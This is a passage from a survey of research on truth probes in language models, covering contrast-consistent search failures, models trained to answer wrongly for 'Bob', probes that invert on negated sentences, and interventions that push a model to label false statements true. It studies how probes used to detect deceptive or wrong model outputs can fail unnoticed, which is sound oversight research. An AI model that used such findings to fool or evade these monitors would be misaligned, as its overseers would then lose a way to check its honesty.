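| CCS | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The probe trained with labels did equally well with all three prompts, so the information was available each time, and the instructions apparently changed how prominent it was. A user who wants to know what a model holds to be true cannot tell from the CCS loss which prompt to trust, and picking the most accurate one requires the labels that CCS was meant to do without.

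Finally, Farquhar and colleagues measured how often CCS and the top principal component gave the same answer. If two methods are each 80 per cent accurate and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the questions. In every case, the two methods agreed more often than this kind of calculation predicted. The team took this as a sign that the consistency requirement contributes little, since the principal component was not designed around it. This is a fairly weak test, because any two reasonable methods will tend to fail on the same hard questions. The evidence is stronger when combined with the similar accuracies that Burns and colleagues had already reported for the two methods.

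### Low loss with chance accuracy on LLaMA

A few months before the Google team's paper, Levinstein and Herrmann saw CCS fail without any planted distractor. They used LLaMA 30b, a left-to-right model from Meta, and two sets of simple sentences, one about scientific facts and the other about companies. They formed contrast pairs from each sentence and its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes reached a very low loss but were between 50 and 57 per cent accurate. The minimum possible score was 50 per cent, because each probe was scored in whichever orientation gave the higher accuracy.

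| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average score, affirmative | Average score, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

About half of the affirmative sentences were true, so a truth probe should have given both the affirmative and the negated sentences an average near 0.5. In the first two layers the averages were close to 1 and 0, which shows that the probe had learned to detect negation. In the third layer it had learned some other feature, equally unrelated to truth, that Levinstein and Herrmann could not identify.

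Subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this, and it does prevent the simplest version for a linear probe, because groups with the same average vector also have the same average weighted sum. But the probe behind these figures was nonlinear, with a hidden layer of 100 neurons, so it could use other differences between the groups. Levinstein and Herrmann got similar results with the other versions they tried, and they accept that a better way of removing the grammatical difference probably exists. CCS also worked well on simple statements in Schouten and Bloem's later tests of a similar model. The LLaMA 30b result therefore shows that a low loss and chance accuracy can occur together on ordinary sentences, but not that they usually do.

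Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual objection does not depend on this experiment. The probabilities of any claim and its opposite add up to 1, including claims that are only partly about truth. For a sentence x and any property P,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1.

A probe that tracks whether a sentence is both true and commonly believed would rarely break the consistency rule on a dataset of undisputed facts. It would break the rule when x is a truth that few people believe, because CCS scores x and its negation as separate sentences, and neither is both true and commonly believed. The property "believed by most people" is harder to exclude, since whenever most people have a view on a question, they believe one side and reject the other. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that requiring probes to obey the remaining laws of probability would rule out some properties but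 would not isolate truth.

### Whether truth-like features are few

CCS could still be useful if only a few features satisfied its loss. Burns (2022), in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, hoped that unsupervised methods might recover the beliefs of models that know more than people do. On this view, a future model might represent what is true, what a typical human would believe and a few other things of that kind. A researcher could list these candidates and would need only a little more information to pick the right one.

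Huben (2022) soon raised doubts in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, questioning whether subtracting the averages was enough to ensure a truth-like feature and suggesting that a model able to play many roles might contain many such features. In 2023 Fabien Roger produced several different probes with low loss and high accuracy by training CCS repeatedly and requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. After twenty rounds the average accuracy had dropped only slightly. Farquhar and colleagues cite Roger's result as showing that there is more than one knowledge-like classifier.

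Twenty directions may represent fewer than twenty concepts. If true and false texts form two well-separated clouds of points in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different planes can divide them, and the corresponding probes will give nearly the same answers. Roger also found that subtracting a single direction, the difference between the average true and average false vectors, reduced accuracy to chance. That fits the idea of one underlying feature that CCS captures only in part. Burns's plan depends on how many low-loss probes disagree about important questions, which Roger's experiment did not measure.

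Farquhar and colleagues expect that number to be large. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs is about as consistent as the model's own, so more logical requirements would not separate them. They offer this as speculation, and their experiments with Alice support it only weakly, because word matching could explain the results more simply. To settle the matter, researchers would need to find out whether a model stores its own view of a question differently from the views it attributes to others, and consistency does not help with that.

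### Cluster normalisation

The problem of planted distractors is easier to address. Laurito and colleagues proposed cluster normalisation, a change to the subtraction step that follows from the exclusive-or explanation. The method first averages the two vectors of each contrast pair. In the example with three neurons, the average is (1, 0, 0) for a "Banana" pair and (−1, 0, 0) for a "Shed" pair. Averaging cancels whatever switches between the halves, including truth, and keeps what they share. The method then groups the pairs by these averages, which in the example puts the "Banana" pairs in one cluster and the "Shed" pairs in another. Finally, it subtracts the average "positive" and "negative" vectors separately within each cluster.

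Within the "Banana" cluster, every "positive" text has the activations (1, 1, 1), so the subtraction gives (0, 0, 0) and removes the combination on the third neuron. Truth remains, because each cluster contains both positive reviews, for which the "positive" answer is true, and negative reviews, for which it is false.

On Mistral-7B, this helped CCS considerably against both distractors:

| Accuracy on film reviews | Random words | Alice's opinion |
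|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Top principal component | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Top principal component with cluster normalisation | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Probe with labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The improvement on random words appeared across six models. Laurito and colleagues also found the original problem milder than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, especially for Alice's opinion.

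Cluster normalisation did not change the effect of prompt wording. Laurito and colleagues expected this, because the literal and professor prompts add the same text to every question and so create no clusters to separate. They also say that the method cannot distinguish a model's knowledge from what it would attribute to a simulated character. Canavan and colleagues later tested it on mathematics problems in which a professor endorsed one of two solutions at random. It did not appreciably improve either CCS or the top principal component, so its success with film reviews may not carry over to other material.

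### Models trained to answer wrongly for Bob

Testing directly whether a probe tracks the truth or the model's answers requires a model that represents the right answer but reliably gives a wrong one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by training eight language models on twelve datasets. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. For example, a model trained on addition accepts a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit is one too high.

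The main test was meant to resemble the supervision of a model that knows more than its users. The researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions, where people could check the answers, and tested them on Bob's hardest ones. They reported how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance each probe recovered:

gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers set the floor, 0.53 on average, and a probe trained on the right answers in Alice's contexts set the ceiling, 0.87.

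| Method | Training examples | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with labels, on contrast pairs | Alice, easy | 75% |
| CCS | Alice, easy | 54% |
| Top principal component | Alice, easy | 54% |
| CCS | All | 15% |
| Top principal component | All | 36% |

The first three rows are encouraging for the search for truth in activations. Each method recovered more than half of the gap on questions that the model had been trained to get wrong. CCS and the principal component also rarely switched to Bob's answers, whereas some probes trained with labels did so in the later layers. An unsupervised probe that worked well on Alice's easy questions could usually be expected to work on Bob's hard ones, but many did not work very well even on Alice's.

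The last two rows are a particular problem for CCS, because its appeal was that it could be trained on questions people cannot answer. When Mallen and colleagues trained it this way, on easy and hard questions from both Alice and Bob, the share of the gap it recovered fell from 54 to 15 per cent (AUROC fell from about 0.71 to about 0.58). The mixed data may have made the name in the prompt a prominent distractor, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

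Varying the prompt wording also made CCS less accurate. On Mistral 7B, CCS trained on Alice's easy questions recovered 67 per cent of the gap with a single prompt format and none of it with a random mixture of formats. The labelled probe on contrast pairs fell only from 87 to 83 per cent. When every prompt in the mixture ended with the same question about whether the statement was factually correct, CCS recovered 52 per cent.

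These models are an easier case than a model that misleads people for reasons of its own. Their training included the right answers for Alice, and Bob's errors follow simple rules. Still, the experiment shows that information about the right answer can remain readable when the output is wrong, and that CCS is not the best way to read it.

### Three further challenges in 2026

Most of these experiments used planted features or specially trained models. Canavan and colleagues looked for conditions that users are likely to meet in practice and tested a wider range of methods. Besides CCS and the top principal component, they tried asking the model directly and repeatedly giving it its own earlier labels as worked examples. They also trained a probe with labels on an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, and applied it to the harder tasks. They tried ways of combining many probes, and of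 combining CCS with the easy labelled data. Most tests used Llama 3.1 8B, and some used the 70B version.

A dataset may contain features more prominent than truth. The researchers started from school mathematics problems, each with one right and one wrong solution. When the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when one of the solutions had unusual punctuation, and less than 2 after a change of tense. One would expect these graded losses if the methods detect whatever is most prominent.

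The other tests of this kind used features that were already in the data. For statements by politicians, Canavan and colleagues asked whether each one was factually correct, but nearly every method's predictions matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Only combinations of many principal components avoided this. For online comments, they asked which were sexually explicit, and most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. Asking the model directly or giving it worked examples didn't solve the problem, so it isn't specific to probes or to the CCS loss.

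Imbalanced training data had less predictable effects. When every solution in the training set was wrong, CCS and the principal component did at least as well as on balanced data, even though subtracting the averages should have removed the information about truth. When every solution was right, they did much worse. The researchers also tested sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When at least 99 per cent of the training examples were harmless, no method ranked the harmful sequences with an AUROC above 0.75 except the probe trained on comparing numbers, which was not trained on the commands. It reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

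The third challenge is questions without a factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed the mathematics problems with political claims, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to right and wrong solutions and middling scores to the political claims. The researchers measured the share of the total variance in scores that came from the mathematics. This share is 50 per cent if a method scores the two kinds of question alike, and approaches 100 per cent if the political claims all get middling scores. Every method that used no labels for the task stayed below 60 per cent, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions with an AUROC above 0.8.

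CCS largely learned to separate mathematics from politics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a March summary of the same work, adds that the method of repeated worked examples marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. A user who saw only the scores could not have told that these questions differed from arithmetic.

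No method was reliable on all three challenges. Combining probes, or adding easy labelled data to CCS, helped in some tests but not in others. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing school mathematics with political claims is artificial, and they did not test methods that retrain the model itself or that use stronger consistency requirements than CCS. Their main worry is that a failure could go unnoticed, because these methods are most useful where nobody has the right answers, for example in detecting illegal actions by an AI system that people would overlook. In such cases, a probe that had learned the wrong feature could keep giving confident scores.

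## Truth probes that failed on negated sentences

Training a probe with labels avoids one weakness of contrast-consistent search (CCS) because it penalises features unrelated to the right answers. But the probe can still learn a feature that matches the right answers throughout the training set but not elsewhere. In 2023, a test on sentences containing "not" showed that a well-known truth probe had learned such a feature. Attempts to explain this failure have since changed how researchers describe truth in a model's activations.

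### A classifier tested on unseen topics

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a language model needs some record of whether a sentence is true to predict what comes next. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" may well be followed by a statement that this is an old misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by a discussion of the other planets. A model with such a record could still produce falsehoods, because it generates one word at a time and may begin a sentence that has few true endings, such as "Pluto is the smallest".

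To look for this record, they compiled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, roughly half of them true. For most topics they filled in sentence templates with values from tables and made false versions by swapping in a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

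The probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 neurons. It took the activations at the last token of a statement and output a number between 0 and 1. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about one subject. They repeated this with each topic held out, using activations from several layers of two Meta models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B. The table gives the results for the best layer of each model.

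| Accuracy (%) | Cities | Inventions | Elements | Animals | Companies | Facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 2 7B | 92 | 89 | 69 | 78 | 87 | 83 | 83 |
| Probe on OPT-6.7b | 81 | 73 | 62 | 61 | 81 | 68 | 71 |
| Probe on BERT | 54 | 55 | 56 | 52 | 55 | 53 | 54 |
| Asking OPT-6.7b, with five examples | 54 | 48 | 57 | 56 | 55 | 51 | 54 |

The same classifier trained on BERT's sentence vectors did little better than guessing, which suggests that the wording of the statements did not indicate whether they were true. Memorisation was not the explanation either, because accuracy on the training data fell from 86.4 to 62.5 per cent when Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels. They concluded that language models internally represent whether a statement is accurate, and proposed running the classifier alongside a model to mark or delete false sentences. However, on 245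 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated, the classifier's accuracy was only 56 to 64 per cent, or 65 to 71 per cent with a tuned threshold.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main result in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* Their retrained classifiers came within half a point of the original average for Llama 2. But they objected that many of the false statements were absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". When they substituted falsehoods that Llama 2 rated about as plausible as the truth, accuracy fell from about 83 to 74 per cent on the five topics they rebuilt. Classifiers trained and tested on the models' own answers to quiz questions averaged below 60 per cent.

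### The same facts with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the classifier on LLaMA 30b, added a set of statements about capital cities, and got similar accuracy on unseen topics. They then tested it on negated versions of the scientific facts and company statements. About half of the negated statements were true.

| Accuracy (%) | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
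| Facts | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts, after more training | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Negated companies | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Negated companies, after more training | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

For the rows marked "after more training", Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on every affirmative dataset and on negated statements from the topic the probes were not tested on. The probes tested on negated facts still did little better than guessing, even though their training data included the labeled affirmative versions of those facts and 550 negated statements about companies.

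Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that goes along with truth in the training data but not in even slightly more general settings. They listed eleven candidates. Six of them are narrower than truth: a sentence may be true and contain no negation, or be true and also

- written in the style of Wikipedia,
- easy to verify online,
- verifiable,
- socially acceptable to assert, or
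- commonly believed.

Three are broader than truth: true or asserted in textbooks, true or believed by most Westerners, and true or ambiguous. The other two are not defined in terms of truth: accepted by the scientific community, and believed by a particular person. A probe for any of these would have done very well on the original statements. More training data could rule out some of them but not all.

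The scores on negated facts give some evidence about what the probes had learned. A probe for "true and contains no negation" would classify every negated sentence as false and get about 50 per cent right. A probe unaffected by "not" would give each negated sentence the same label as its affirmative version, so its accuracy would be about 100 − 82 = 18 per cent. The actual scores were around 40 per cent, between these two figures, so whatever the probes had learned was partly reversed on negated sentences.

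Azaria and Mitchell's paper had included two negated sentences as examples, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". Both are false, and the classifier correctly gave them low scores. But a classifier that gave every negated sentence a low score would have done the same.

### Association and truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for an explanation in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built datasets of short, undisputed statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the relative size of two numbers. Each dataset used a fixed template. They also negated the city and Spanish statements, and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". For comparison, they made a dataset called "likely" of non-factual text ending in either the most probable or the hundredth most probable next token.

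This last dataset was meant to separate truth from probability, which often go together. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability was 0.85 for city statements. For their negations it was −0.63, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France.

To find where to probe for truth, Marks and Tegmark asked the model at the end of a prompt whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true. They then replaced its activations, one token and layer at a time, with those from a prompt about Toronto. The answer moved towards "TRUE" when they replaced activations at the city's name, the end of the statement, or the final token, where the model forms its answer. They interpreted the activations at the end of the statement as holding its truth value.

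True and false statements separated clearly in these activations, but not always along the same direction. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false city statements was opposite to the one for their negations in the early layers, at right angles to it in the middle layers, and roughly the same in later layers.

Marks and Tegmark suggested that the early layers represent something like close association. Closely associated words, such as "Beijing" and "China", remain associated when the sentence contains "not", but they make an affirmative sentence true and a negated one false. True and false sentences would therefore separate in opposite directions in the two datasets if association is much more prominent than truth, and in the same direction if truth is more prominent.

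Probes trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones because association and truth both helped them fit the training data, and nothing in that data separated the two. When the training data included both city statements and their negations, the probes did better on other datasets, mainly on negated Spanish statements. The direction also applied across topics. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95 per cent accurate on Spanish translations.

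### Changing the model's verdict

Marks and Tegmark also compared ways of finding the direction. They preferred the difference of means, which is the average vector for true statements minus the average for false ones. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, can find a different direction. Suppose that a layer has two neurons, that truth adds (1, 0) for a true statement and (−1, 0) for a false one, and that an unrelated feature adds varying multiples of (1, 1). The unrelated feature blurs scores along (1, 0), but it cancels out along (1, −1), where every true statement scores 1 and every false one scores −1. Logistic regression therefore tends towards (1, −1), which separates true statements from false ones better. The difference of means is (2, 0), which points in the truth direction.

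Researchers can test which direction the model uses by intervening on its activations. Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the activations of false Spanish statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured the change in how the model labeled the statements. On their scale, 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. Suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, a gap of 1.2. An intervention that raises the average for false statements to 0.42 closes 1.02 of that gap, so its effect is 0.85.

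The table shows the effects in the 13-billion-parameter model, first for making false statements seem true and then for the reverse.

| Training data | Difference of means | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.13, 0.19 | – |
| Cities and negations | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.31, 0.73 |
| Number comparisons, larger and smaller | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.08, 0.17 |
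| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.05, 0.08 | – |

The probes had similar accuracy on these statements, so the table shows that a probe's accuracy reveals little about whether the model uses the direction the probe found. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means probe had a smaller advantage, and logistic regression did at least as well in some tests.

The last row weakens the claim that the direction represents truth. The "likely" dataset contains no factual statements, but its difference of means changed verdicts almost as well as some truth directions did. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on affirmative Spanish statements, so making a statement seem more probable may also make it seem true. An intervention on negated statements would have separated the two better. The classification results are stronger evidence that the direction is not just probability,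 because probes trained on likely text did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that undisputed statements cannot separate truth from what people commonly believe.

### A general direction and a polarity-sensitive one

These results left open whether a model has one truth direction or a separate one for each type of sentence. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that two directions are enough for the types they studied. Their model of an activation vector a is

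a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

where μ is the average vector of the dataset, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

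The product τ·p is the truth value the sentence would have without "not". "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so τ·p = (−1)(−1) = 1, the same as for "Paris is in France". In these datasets, t_P therefore corresponds to Marks and Tegmark's close association. It doesn't represent the presence of "not", because each dataset contains sentences of only one polarity, and subtracting the dataset's average μ removes the difference between polarities.

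To estimate the directions, Bürger and colleagues chose the t_G and t_P that minimised the squared error of the model. With equal numbers of each type of statement, this is the same as taking half the difference between the true and false averages, first for affirmative statements and then for negated ones:

affirmative: t_A = t_G + t_P

negated: t_N = t_G − t_P

Adding the two and halving gives t_G. Subtracting the second from the first and halving gives t_P.

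The study used six topics, each with affirmative and negated statements, and focused on layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, where the activations for true and false statements were furthest apart. Along the general truth direction, t_G, the AUROC was 0.98 for affirmative and negated statements combined. Along the polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, on topics left out of the training data.

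Bürger and colleagues then looked for further dimensions. Within each dataset, they averaged the activations for true statements and for false statements separately, which removes variation unrelated to truth. Two principal components accounted for more than 60 per cent of the remaining variation, and they nearly coincided with t_G and t_P. Adding statements with "and" or "or" and statements in German produced no third component of similar size. After both directions were removed, true and false city statements could still be separated, but only along a direction that failed on other topics. They found similar planes in models from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 families.

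Bürger and colleagues built a classifier that scores each statement along t_G and along a direction that separates affirmative from negated sentences, so that it can apply a different threshold to each type. On unseen topics it was 93.9 per cent accurate, about the same as logistic regression at 94.6. They also tested it on short role-plays, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem from a buyer. It correctly sorted 94 per cent of the clear lies and clear truths, compared with 79 per cent for logistic regression and 90.5 per cent for the difference of means. Most of the lies came from prompts with an incentive to lie, so a detector of incentives might also have scored well. The classifier got 82 per cent of the honest answers to such prompts right on average, but there were only six, too few to settle whether it was detecting lies or incentives.

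### Why a probe trained on affirmative sentences inverts

The model makes it possible to calculate what happens to a probe trained only on affirmative sentences. Suppose it uses the difference of means, so that its direction is t_G + t_P, up to a positive factor. After subtraction of the average, a negated statement has the vector τ·(t_G − t_P). Its score is

(t_G + t_P) · τ(t_G − t_P)

= τ(|t_G|² − t_G·t_P + t_P·t_G − |t_P|²)

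= τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

The middle terms cancel, so this holds even if the two directions are not at right angles. If t_G is longer than t_P, true negated statements score above false ones. If t_P is longer, the factor in brackets is negative and the order reverses. If the lengths are equal, the probe cannot separate true negated statements from false ones.

An affirmative statement has the vector τ·(t_G + t_P), and its score is

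τ|t_G + t_P|² = τ(|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

if the directions are at right angles. This factor is always positive, so tests on affirmative statements give no warning of the reversal.

For a layer with two neurons, let t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2):

| Statement | τ | p | Vector after subtraction | Score along t_G + t_P | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
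| Paris is in Italy | −1 | 1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Italy | 1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative probe gets the first two statements right and the last two wrong, while the general direction gets all four right.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, reports figures from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Chinese model, that allow a numerical check. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones, so it ranked the negated facts almost perfectly in the wrong order. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated facts. The cosine between t_A and t_N, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.415. For t_G and t_P at right angles, the model gives

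cos(t_A, t_N) = (|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²).

A cosine of −0.415 then means that |t_P|² is about 2.4 times |t_G|², which is the condition for inversion.

Vicidomini also looked for the direction of greatest variation in the differences between true and false statements, across a mix of affirmative and negated pairs. This direction was closely aligned with t_P (cosine 0.959) and only weakly aligned with t_G (cosine 0.157). A method that picks the most prominent difference would therefore have found association instead of truth, even though every pair differed in truth.

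### How the two directions change with depth

Bürger and colleagues based their analysis of each model on a single layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results come from Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers.

A probe trained on affirmative city statements was almost perfect on other affirmative city statements from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, its AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning it almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both. High accuracy on affirmative statements therefore did not show which layers had a direction that would also work on negated ones.

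Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G about 0.10. At layer 12, they explained about 0.33 each. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was shrinking.

These figures can be put into the formula as a rough illustration. Since τ and τ·p only take the values 1 and −1, the variance along each direction is proportional to its squared length. At layer 7, the average score of a true negated statement, relative to that of a true affirmative one, should be

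(0.10 − 0.38) / (0.10 + 0.38) ≈ −0.58.

The negative sign matches the inversion that Poulis and colleagues observed. At layer 12 the ratio is 0, so a probe trained on affirmative statements should be unable to separate true negated statements from false ones. Bürger and colleagues found much the same at layer 12 of the closely related Llama 3 8B. In later layers the ratio becomes positive. The calculation assumes that the directions are at right angles and that the probe uses the difference of means, but Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression. It also predicts only average scores, while the AUROC depends on the spread of individual scores around them.

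The same ratio is the cosine between t_A and t_N, so it also describes the rotation Marks and Tegmark had seen in Llama 2 13B. A value near −1 means that affirmative and negated statements separate in opposite directions, 0 means that the two directions are at right angles, and a value near 1 means that they are nearly the same.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane Bürger and colleagues found reflects a transitional stage of processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. This is a plausible account of how a model handles "not". To judge "Paris is not in Italy", the model first has to work out whether Paris is in Italy and then apply the negation. Poulis and colleagues say the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, but on Bürger and colleagues' definition of t_P, these probes capture whether the sentence would be true without "not".

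Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) provide causal evidence for a similar combination in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*. Their prompts state an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and ask whether a claim must be true. When the assumption and the claim describe the same event, the answer depends on whether their polarities agree. Swapping certain parts of the activations between prompts changed the models' answers as this rule predicts. The prompts supplied the facts, so the experiment does not show how a model negates facts from memory.

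Depth does not explain every failure. Levinstein and Herrmann saw partial inversion in roughly the last eight of LLaMA 30b's 60 layers, where t_G should have dominated if that model behaved like Llama 3.1. The difference might be due to their older model, their nonlinear probe, or their more varied statements.

The main practical claim of *Truth is Universal* also still holds after the revision. Bürger and colleagues called the plane universal because it appeared in several models, and did not claim that it kept the same form at every layer. A shrinking t_P also does not make t_G less useful. *Social Priors* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.0 for t_G within both affirmative and negated statements in the larger Qwen3-32B, using simple sentences about cities and Spanish words. On 200 other statements, t_G had a median AUROC of 0.96 across 15 models. But at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it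 detected a median of half the positive cases.

### Harder statements

Negation adds one step to the recall of a fact. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that need more steps, while keeping the subject fixed. One set contained claims about how many cities in a list are in a given country, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Another contained equations with one, two or three arithmetic operations.

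The best layer for detecting truth depended on the task. Probes were nearly perfect in the early to middle layers for single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts joined with "and". They worked best in much later layers for arithmetic and for counting in longer lists.

Probes often failed on harder versions of the task they were trained on. At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the information was present but along a different direction. Most of the drop occurred when a third city was added. With only two cities, the model can check whether both are in the country without counting.

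Probes trained on arithmetic had mixed results. A probe trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simpler factual statements, so these two quite different kinds of statement shared some of the direction. But a probe trained on equations with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on equations with three.

These failures may have different causes. Poulis and colleagues did not measure whether the models could answer the questions correctly. If a model has not computed that (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) is 13, no probe can find a representation of whether the equation is true. The low scores on long equations may therefore reflect the limits of the model's arithmetic. This explanation fits the lists of five cities less well, because a probe trained on that task recovered much of the answer. Harder statements were also longer, so length may have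 affected the results too.

### Asking the model to judge

Most of these experiments gave the model a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt that began "Is the following correct?" and ended with "Answer:". For the simpler factual statements, the truth directions under the two prompts were almost at right angles. Probes trained on bare statements lost accuracy sharply at some layers when the prompt included a request for a judgement. Different wordings of the request gave similar directions, so including a request mattered more than how it was worded.

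Asking also improved some transfer between tasks. The average AUROC of the one-operation arithmetic probe on simple factual statements rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and the two-operation probe, which had transferred weakly from bare equations, reached 0.96. In the Gemma models, transfer improved mainly from counting tasks to simple facts. No prompt made probes for simple facts work well on the longer counting tasks.

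Control prompts tested which parts of the wording mattered. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made almost no difference. Removing the word "Answer" brought the direction close to the one for bare statements, even though the prompt still contained the question. Putting a meaningless phrase, "Green table running bright", before the statement and "Answer:" after it also changed the direction, but less, and did not improve transfer. The effect seems to require both a request for a judgement and a cue to answer.

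One possible reason is that a probe placed after the cue "Answer:" partly detects what the model is about to output. In Marks and Tegmark's replacement experiment, the activations at the end of the prompt encoded the model's upcoming answer, while those at the end of the statement appeared to encode the statement's truth value. If a model is about to give a false answer on purpose, its upcoming output could be the opposite of what a truth probe is meant to find.

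## How far a truth direction carries over to other subjects and tasks

Most experiments with negation used short statements about cities, animals or the meanings of words. To be useful in practice, a truth probe also has to work on other material, such as answers to exam questions and solutions to mathematics problems. Researchers disagree about how well probes do this. Some think a model has one general truth direction, while others think it has many, each tied to a kind of task.

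### From statements to questions

A probe could carry over from one dataset to another just because the two share wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this explanation for Marks and Tegmark's probes by training a classifier on short sequences of words instead of activations. After training on city statements and their negations, the classifier got 50 per cent of negated Spanish translations right, which is chance. Marks and Tegmark's probes got 96 per cent right on one Llama 2 model and 99 per cent on a larger one, so shared wording does not explain their success.

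Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple statements and tested them on increasingly different material. They first tested transfer from affirmative to negated statements, using six topics and eight Llama models. They counted a transfer as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded on all six in the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 70B. Bao and colleagues concluded that only capable models have a consistent truth direction, and that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann had reported was due to the model rather than the probe. But an AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, so the threshold was lenient, and the study used only one layer of each model. In Llama 3.1 8B it used layer 12, which is close to the depth at which Poulis and colleagues found affirmative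 and negated statements separating along unrelated directions. Depth may therefore explain part of the difference.

The results on questions are more impressive. Probes trained on affirmative and negated statements were tested on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and ranked right answers above wrong ones better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Adding three wrong worked examples to the prompt made almost no difference, which suggests the probes were responding to the final answer rather than the prompt as a whole.

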